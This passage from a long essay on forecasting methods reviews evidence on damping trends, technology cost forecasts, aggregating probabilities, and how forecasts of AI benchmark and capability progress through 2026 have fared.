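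If a trend has been steady for as long as anyone has measured it, the fitted φ will be close to 1, even if the trend is about to flatten. For example, a product's sales can grow steadily for years and then level off once most potential customers have bought it. Past sales alone may give no warning of this, so the forecaster needs to know something about the market.

### What later competitions found

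The most accurate method in M3 was a new one called Theta, with an average error of 13.0%, against 13.6% for the damped trend. M3 used a symmetric percentage error, which penalizes a forecast ten times too high the same as one ten times too low. Theta's inventors took several pages of algebra to describe it, but *Unmasking the Theta method* (Hyndman and Billah, 2001) showed that it was equivalent to a simple smoothing method plus a constant trend, equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

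Theta therefore shrinks the slope with w = 0.5 at every horizon. If the shop's sales fit a straight line with a slope of 10, Theta predicts about 150 coats in ten months and 200 in twenty, while the damped trend with φ = 0.9 never goes above 190. The two forecasts are close at ten months but diverge in the long run, because Theta's keeps growing.

The next competition, M4, had 100,000 series. Its organizers set a benchmark by averaging three simple forecasts, one with no trend, one with an undamped trend and one with a damped trend. If all three started from the shop's current level and trend, with φ = 0.9, the average would be 153 coats in ten months. Averaging them thus also shrinks the trend. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, none of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat this benchmark.

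Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put "dampen trends/growth rates" first in a list of five principles. Their own entry, which used a damped trend and averaged several forecasts, did well on many measures. They didn't claim to know the ideal amount of damping, and they described their simplified version of Theta's halving of the trend as arbitrary. They also warned that the ranking of methods can change between subsets of the data.

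The M4 organizers removed the names and dates from the series, so nobody could use knowledge of what the numbers meant. This made the comparison between formulas fair, but forecasters usually know what their data describe. They may know that a company has just doubled its advertising budget or that a market is nearly saturated, and none of these methods could use that information. The competitions are good evidence about how far to trust a trend when a forecaster has only the past data.

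*Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (Fildes, Hibon and colleagues, 1998) found that "robust trend", which extends a typical past change in a straight line, was the best method for 261 telecommunications series with steadier trends. Other methods beat it on the 1,001 series of the first M-competition. Theta did much worse than the damped trend on the telecommunications data because it cut steady trends in half.

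Damping still beat Holt's method on the telecommunications series, but a constant, undamped trend did better than both. This is probably because Holt's method keeps revising the trend in response to recent data, and so picks up noise. Damping limits the harm from a badly estimated trend, but when the underlying trend is constant, estimating it from the whole history works better.

### The Golden Rule and its exception for Moore's law

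The broadest defense of damping is *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015). Its rule is "be conservative", and it gives 28 guidelines for doing so. Armstrong and colleagues first took this to mean predicting less change when uncertain, but they dropped that definition because predicting less change can conflict with what people know. For example, they thought it would be a mistake to cut growth forecasts for a poor country that had just removed many barriers to trade. They finally defined a conservative forecast as one consistent with all relevant knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods.

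One guideline is to damp trends in variable or unstable series. Across eight papers, damping reduced error by an average of 12%, and it improved accuracy in seven of them. An earlier review by Armstrong put the average reduction at about 4.6%. Both figures suggest a modest benefit, but the eight papers are not fully independent evidence, because at least three used the series from the first M-competition and Gardner was an author of three.

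Armstrong and colleagues made an exception for Moore's law, which they described as computer performance doubling roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century, and they saw reason to expect its causes to persist. They wrote that forecasting a slowdown would not be conservative without strong evidence that those causes had changed. They made a similar exception for cases where something new, such as a much better product, should speed up a trend.

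Both sides of the argument about AI could use this exception. Some of the growth behind AI has been as steady as Moore's law, and it has known causes, such as spending on computing power. But most measurements of what AI can do cover only a few years, and another guideline is not to forecast further ahead than the data go back. When a longer forecast is unavoidable, Armstrong and colleagues would damp the trend toward zero or average it with the trends of similar cases. Their evidence came from a study in which forecasters used 13 weeks of sales data to predict new medicines' first-year sales. Using the average growth of similar products reduced the error by 43% compared with a standard marketing model. The reference class worked here, but the forecasters had records of many similar launches.

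Another guideline covers trends that conflict with their apparent causes, such as rising sales when everything experts know suggests that sales should fall. For 20 such yearly series from the first M-competition, ignoring the trend reduced the median error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead. Knowledge of causes can therefore be a reason to shrink a trend more, as it was here, or not to shrink it at all, as with Moore's law.

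Gardner welcomed the paper but objected to three of its four guidelines on trends. He thought people would find it hard to recognize a change in causes as it happened. He also thought the warning about short records was too cautious. He regularly forecast how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem. Mergers and policy changes often made the older data irrelevant, so he had to forecast further ahead than the remaining record went back, and he had strong reasons to expect growth throughout. He knew of no evidence for another guideline, which was to pull a recent trend toward the long-term one when they point in opposite directions. A real turning point, such as the end of a product's growth phase, looks at first like a temporary departure from the long-term trend.

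He preferred to fit the damping parameter φ to the data, but conceded that this may make forecasts too low for strongly trending series. He also quoted Stephen Schnaars, who reviewed technology forecasts and found the largest errors in those based on accelerating growth.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, admitted that nobody had tested the conflicting-trends guideline and that only one study supported the short-records guideline. They still found the logic compelling, since five years of data can't justify much confidence in a forecast of dramatic change 50 years ahead. This example and Gardner's airline example are both persuasive, and they differ mostly in how far ahead the forecaster is looking and how well they understand the causes.

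In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) argued that a rule that works on average can fail in particular cases, and that forecasters should choose a method by studying the data. They tested several methods on 998 long monthly series from M3, comparing each method's absolute errors with those of a benchmark that repeated the latest value, adjusted for the season. Forecasts with an undamped trend had errors 19% larger than the benchmark's, while those with a damped trend had errors 6% smaller, the best result of all the methods.

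Fildes and Petropoulos got almost the same result for the 894 series with a statistically significant trend. The undamped method's errors were again 19% larger than the benchmark's, while the damped method's were 5% smaller. So a clear past trend was not enough to justify extending it in a straight line. They added that the strong performance of Theta, whose trend is constant, should temper this conclusion.

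Green and colleagues pointed out that these results favor damping. Fildes and Petropoulos made a better case against heavy shrinkage with a model of gasoline prices. One guideline recommends shrinking the estimated effects of different causes, and its most extreme form gives every cause the same weight. With 24 months of data, equal weights predicted prices up to six months ahead about as well as the ordinary estimates. With 108 months, equal weights increased the error by 14%. This difference agrees with the formula for w.

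Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, objected that the words "conservative" and "golden rule" could mislead people. He also called for research on how far the guidelines should apply to probabilities and ranges. Green and colleagues thought this suggestion was sensible, but they rejected the idea that scientific forecasting stops applying when a situation is new or might end in catastrophe.

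Goodwin's question matters for AI because the tests of damping measured how close a single predicted number came to the actual one. A forecaster could use them to defend moving a median date later, but they don't show how wide the range around that date should be. They help even less with the probability of a catastrophe, because that probability isn't extrapolated from a trend that a fitted φ could damp.

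## What the record of technology and long-range forecasts shows

The forecasting competitions mostly covered sales and economic figures a few years ahead. People who forecast new technologies look further into the future, often have little past data, and often want the technology to succeed. Their forecasts of new markets have usually been far too optimistic, but forecasts of solar power were far too cautious about how much its cost would fall.

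### New products and markets

Marketing professor Steven Schnaars reviewed decades of technology forecasts in his book *Megamistakes* (1989). Only about 20% proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. In an earlier article, Schnaars and Conrad Berenson had found that fewer than one in four came true, as Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* reports.

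Many of the forecasts were badly wrong. In 1966 the engineering company TRW asked 27 top scientists to predict future products. A Los Angeles Times review of Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989) lists some of their predictions, including a nuclear power plant on the moon in 1980 and robot soldiers that would do most of the fighting by 1990. In 1969 a study for the phone company AT&T predicted that Americans would have 3 million picture phones by 1985, but hardly anyone bought one. Schnaars thought this was partly because of the high price and partly because people gained little from seeing each other during an ordinary call.

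Other forecasts correctly predicted that a product would succeed but expected it too soon. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book, describes an executive who predicted in 1968 that fax machine sales would reach 500,000 within a few years. Businesses were using only 4,000 of the machines for correspondence at the time. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, after the machines had become much faster and cheaper. Video recorders and microwave ovens took more than 20 years to find a large market.

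Vipul Naik (2014), in *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, pointed out that several of Schnaars's failures have since succeeded in some form. People now make video calls on phones and computers, for example. A 20-year delay would ruin a company that had invested in the product, but it matters much less to someone asking whether the technology will ever exist. Schnaars's cases are therefore a better reason to push back a predicted arrival date than to doubt that the technology will arrive at all.

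Schnaars ended the book by advising readers to assume that the future will be similar to the present, which in the shrinkage formula would mean a weight close to zero on any predicted change. His evidence doesn't support going that far. He and Berenson had set out to study forecasts of growth markets, and a sample like that will contain many predicted booms that never happened but few booms that nobody predicted. We can also learn little about overconfidence from the 20% success rate without knowing how sure the forecasters were. If they had given each product a 20% chance, they would have been well calibrated.

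Schnaars made an exception for computers, the only industry in which he thought very optimistic forecasts had consistently come true. In 1962 the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Few businesses had a computer then, but portable ones were common by the time Schnaars wrote. He thought a forecast's accuracy depended less on how fast an industry was changing than on whether it kept changing in the same direction. This agrees with the evidence that damping helps most when trends are erratic.

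Naik thought this exception deserved more than two pages, since a technology that keeps growing exponentially will eventually matter more than all the ones that don't. He suggested that computing was different because many companies stood to gain from better chips, and because chip makers could improve their products without asking consumers to change their habits. Companies that sold picture phones, by contrast, had to persuade people to use them. If Naik is right, a forecaster should shrink a prediction about what a technology can do less than a prediction about how many people will use it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, which criticizes *MIT Technology Review*'s record of picking breakthroughs, likewise recommends watching for technologies that improve rapidly over many years, as computer chips have.

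### A simple model of falling costs

A technology's cost is easier to score than a prediction about its market. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a very simple forecasting method on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost follows a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

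The drift, μ, is the same every year. If it is −0.10, the cost tends to fall by about 10% a year. The shock is random and its effect is permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level and doesn't return to the old trend line. To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the past m years and assumed it would continue throughout the forecast period, which corresponds to φ = 1 in the damped trend method.

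These forecasts can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the estimate of the drift contains an error that grows with every year of the forecast. Suppose yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K. Over τ years, their sum has a variance of K²τ. The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore:

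K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If the record is short, the part from misjudging the drift soon becomes the larger one. With five years of data, it equals the part from new shocks in a forecast five years ahead and is four times as large in a forecast 20 years ahead. The table uses K = 0.15, the value for solar panels. An entry of 2 means that a one-standard-deviation error would make the actual cost twice or half the forecast.

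| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 16 years of data | 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from points in the past and comparing them with what happened next. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula above implies. Unusually good and bad years tended to come in runs, and once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well. The realistic ranges are therefore even wider than those in the table.

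For horizons of up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for the forecasts to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although they had much less data. Forecasts also improved as they used more years of history, up to 16, which suggests that rates of progress didn't change often enough to make the older data misleading. These results support damping forecasts very little and giving them a wide range. In their forecast for solar panels, Farmer and Lafond assumed that costs would keep falling by about 10% a year, but still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

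This approach affects a timeline differently from shrinkage. Suppose a technology will be useful once its log cost has fallen by 1 (a 63% reduction in cost), and log cost is falling by 0.10 a year. The technology should arrive in ten years. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, it will arrive in 20 years, ten years or just under seven. The median is still ten years, but the average rises to about 12 because the late date is much further from the median than the early one. A forecaster who is unsure about a steady trend should therefore lengthen the late tail without necessarily moving the median.

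### Which technologies count as improving

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One of these was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. For several decades, experts' cost forecasts for American nuclear plants had been too low by a factor of about three.

Farmer and Lafond used the complete record to decide which technologies to drop, but someone forecasting at the time would not have known which trends would stall. This selection probably makes undamped trends look safer than they are. Improving technologies are also hard to identify early on. With K = 0.15 and five years of data, the estimated drift has a standard error of 0.067 (0.15 divided by the square root of 5), so a measured improvement of 10% a year could easily be luck. After 33 years the standard error is 0.026, and luck is a very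 unlikely explanation for the same measured rate.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, for example, costs about as much as it did 140 years ago. If the reference class is all technologies, the base rate of progress is therefore close to zero, and shrinking solar panel forecasts toward it would have made them much worse. Among technologies with a long record of exponential improvement, however, the improvement usually continues. Both classes are reasonable for a technology that has only just begun to improve, but the second is clearly better after several decades of falling costs.

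There can also be good reason to expect a slowdown. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, which implies that they fall more slowly when doublings take longer. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that it usually performs about as well as assuming a constant yearly improvement, because production tends to grow exponentially.

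But the two rules give different forecasts once production growth slows. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. If production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year. If the market fills up and the next doubling takes six years, they fall by less than 4% a year. A forecaster who uses Wright's rule can therefore damp the yearly trend according to expected production, which is easier to defend than picking φ by intuition. Progress can also speed up. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

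### Energy forecasts that were too cautious

Solar power is the clearest case in which assuming a slowdown did harm. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams made them using models that help guide climate policy. On average, they projected that costs would fall 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of 6% or more, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have reduced costs by 23%, while the actual rate reduced them by 80%.

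Many of these models used Wright's rule but added limits, such as a *floor cost* below which the price could never fall, or a maximum speed at which countries could install solar panels. The modelers needed some limits to keep their models from projecting impossibly fast growth. But solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for having floors. Applying Wright's rule without a floor in 2010 would have predicted the 2020 cost much more accurately than any of the projections did. By adding floors, the modelers had in effect shrunk a well-measured trend toward an assumed number.

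The research teams called their results projections and did not intend them as forecasts. Solar power is also an unusually successful technology, so its record can't show how often caution is a mistake. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made a broader comparison, using forecasts of 2019 costs for six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts and others from four simple models based on past costs.

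The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*. But both the models and the experts expected too little progress in almost every technology, so forecasting even less progress would generally have made their forecasts worse.

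The longest of these forecasts looked only ten years ahead. All six technologies benefited from the same climate policies, so one unexpected change could have caused most of the errors. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers a single period and a group of related technologies. The comparison therefore doesn't justify assuming that technology forecasts are generally too pessimistic. It is better evidence that experts give ranges that are too narrow, a problem that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people's judgments on many other subjects.

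A different solar forecast went wrong in the other direction. In an aside, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth in solar energy production and got 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. *Global Electricity Review 2025* (Ember, 2025) put solar's share of electricity at 6.9% in 2024, and its share of all energy was much smaller. The simple trend was far too high, and the agency's scenario is probably too low. A forecast between the two would have been better than either. Output can't keep growing by around 40% a year once it is a large part of the energy supply, but there is no such obvious limit on how far the cost of a solar panel can fall.

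A reference class can be useful for technologies that have no record of their own. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much builders must customize it for each site, rather than predicting its costs. The forecaster then uses the rates of improvement of technologies with similar ratings. When researchers tested this on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. The experts seem to have been better at judging which technologies were similar than at predicting prices.

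### Forecasts decades ahead

Reviews of longer-range forecasts give mixed results, but forecasts about computing usually do best. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely by the end of the 20th century. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, 2018) assessed forecasts made in the 1990s for around 2020. It found fairly high accuracy overall, and much better results for technologies that gather or process information than for those with physical effects.

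*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

This seems to contradict Schnaars, who found mostly excessive optimism. The results may differ because the two studies collected different forecasts. Fye and colleagues also measured how long predicted events took to happen, which can't be done for events that still haven't happened. If they left such events out, they left out some of the forecasts that were most clearly too early. Even so, their result is a reason not to add the same number of years to every technology forecast.

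Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in this literature, including further reviews by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) that one can learn surprisingly little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few include a probability. Researchers usually have no simple baseline to compare them with, so they can't tell whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious. The forecasters often had little reason to care about accuracy. The literature is therefore only weak evidence about whether long-range forecasts are good or bad.

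Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and noted that the field has no generally accepted best method. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that the relatively accurate ones understood their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. The poor ones often relied on one big idea and rarely examined their errors seriously. Luu's findings support using the inside view, but only for people who check it against results.

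Philip Tetlock's work avoids some of Muehlhauser's complaints, because Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities for precise events. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time.

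Such changes are rare, so anyone who predicts the base rate will get a good score. An invented example shows how hard it is to do better. Suppose one of 20 countries will acquire nuclear weapons. An expert correctly identifies the only five serious candidates but overconfidently gives each a 60% chance. The table shows the total Brier penalty across all 20 countries, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Each of the 5 candidates | Each of the other 15 | Total penalty |
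|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's raw forecast | 60% | 0% | 1.60 |
| Base rate | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Expert's forecast shrunk with w = 0.4 | 27% | 3% | 0.84 |
| Best possible with the expert's knowledge | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |

The expert has valuable knowledge but still forecasts less accurately than the base rate. Shrinking the expert's forecast toward the base rate keeps most of that knowledge and removes most of the overconfidence, so the result is more accurate than either. Comparing only raw expert forecasts with base rates can easily miss this, so experts who do worse in that comparison shouldn't necessarily be ignored.

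### Why groups can be too cautious

The average of many forecasts is often underconfident, even though individual forecasters are often overconfident. Researchers found that they could improve pooled forecasts by doing the opposite of shrinkage, called *extremizing*, which moves a pooled probability away from 50% and toward 0% or 100%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues explained why this works. One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the right answer is 95% and five people say 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 60%. Errors below 95% can be much larger than errors above it, so the average is only 88%. The median is 95%, so using the median avoids the problem. The same effect pulls an average up when the right answer is close to zero, which may partly explain why the mean risk in the 2023 survey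 of AI researchers was so much higher than the median.

The other reason also affects medians. People who know they have only part of the evidence sensibly keep their estimates closer to 50%. But when others have different parts of the evidence, the group knows more than any of its members.

Suppose five analysts all start from 50%. Each then sees a different piece of evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each correctly says 70%, so the mean and the median are both 70%. Someone who saw all five pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and get about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. If all five analysts had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%.

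| Independent pieces of evidence among the analysts | Right answer when all of them say 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a formula in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. They convert each probability into *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't. They then average the log odds, multiply the average by a number fitted to past forecasts, and convert the result back into a probability. A multiplier above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. In a test with more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, this method was more accurate than several common ways of combining forecasts.

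Forecasters can be overconfident individually and too cautious as a group. Suppose that when a certain kind of forecaster says 90%, the event happens only 75% of the time. The odds should then be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which means halving the log odds. If five such forecasters all say 90% and each has independent evidence, the reader should correct each forecast to 75% and then combine them, which gives 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But if their evidence overlaps so much that it is worth only one and a half independent pieces, the result is about 84%, and the reader should lower the group's forecast. The right multiplier for the group's log odds is roughly the weight one forecaster should get (here 0.5) times the effective number of independent pieces of evidence.

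A single person's striking forecast about AI should therefore usually shrink more than the median of a large survey. No one else's errors offset that person's, and readers may have heard the forecast only because it was striking. A survey median is little affected by extreme answers, and respondents may have already moderated their answers to allow for what they didn't know. But the median deserves only limited extra confidence, because AI researchers share much of their evidence.

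For rare events, the forecasters' starting point also matters. The geopolitical forecasters' extremizing formula moves probabilities away from 50%, which is sensible if 50% is a fair starting point. But suppose five experts start from a base rate of 1%, and each has independent evidence that doubles the odds of a catastrophe, so each says about 2%. Someone with all the evidence would double the starting odds five times and say 24%, while the formula would push the 2% closer to zero.

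The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. If the panelists have some separate evidence, their combined knowledge supports a figure above 5% had they started from 1%, but below 5% had they started from 10%. Without knowing their starting point, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the panel's estimate up or down.

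## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

The famous early predictions greatly overestimated how fast AI would progress, but most of the forecasts that researchers have scored since 2021 underestimated it.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and current predictions were much like old ones that had already failed.

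Simon's 20-year forecast would have been more accurate with a later date. By 2012, readers also had a reference class of seemingly failed predictions, which gave them a reason to move other 20-year forecasts later too. But that class was weaker evidence than it looked. Some of its predictions were recent, with target dates in the 2030s, and people remember Simon's because it was so bold.

### The 2022 tournament

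The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized, also asked about the near future. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.

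By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
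| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress was faster than expected on all four. A year after the gold medal, several AI systems got a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Shrinking every forecast of technological progress toward no change would have improved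 the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse.

Individual participants did no better overall than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median didn't beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. For AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly, the recent trend was a much better anchor than no change.

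The superforecasters may have been wrong because they expected too little investment in AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of AI spending with figures from the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters started from $35 million and expected annual growth of 6–11%, which gives at most about $53 million after four years. Epoch AI started from $60 million and used annual growth of 34–91%, which gives $190–800 million over the same period.

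An earlier contest produced similar errors. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. Results on the MATH benchmark fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts, Sarma and colleagues report. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, while superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind missed by the most. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters again underestimated progress. Their good record on geopolitics evidently didn't carry over to AI benchmarks, at least not quickly.

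### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have also underestimated progress in their own field. In mid-2022, AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to write a high school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. They expected both to take years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, whose combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By late 2026, AI agents were completing software tasks that take a skilled person a full day, so this forecast was probably too cautious as well.

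Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers forecast when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had himself put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

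Shrinking toward a class of slow-moving technologies would have made these forecasts worse. But checking forecasts of distant dates this early is biased, because it can only expose the ones that expected too little progress. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but nobody can show before 2054 that such a forecast was too early. Forecasts of the state of AI on a fixed date don't have this problem.

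### One-year forecasts

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results. The last column below shows the actual change as a percentage of the predicted change. A figure under 100% means that shrinking the forecast toward the starting value would have made it more accurate.

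| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
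| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The forecasts for four of the five benchmarks needed no shrinkage. Halving every predicted change would have worsened the forecasts for all five benchmarks and for revenue. It would have improved only the forecast of public concern, where most of the expected reaction didn't occur.

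These participants did much better on benchmarks than those in the 2022 tournament, but they were forecasting only a year ahead, and many of them followed AI closely. Some starting values were also out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% when some participants answered, so the true share for that benchmark was lower than 78%.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month since the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, and the institute compares their forecasts with those of members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.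 Most of the forecasts were far less extreme than the warnings from heads of AI companies.

Some of the panel's numbers are easy to misread. The average expert's 23% for a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030 is the share of panelists whom the expert expects to say that this scenario best matches reality, not the probability of the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

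Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though it did so by solving only 5 problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part.

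In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

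The panel also forecast when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) gives median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. The superforecasters had warned that an early AI win would mean little, partly because many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where machines have an advantage.

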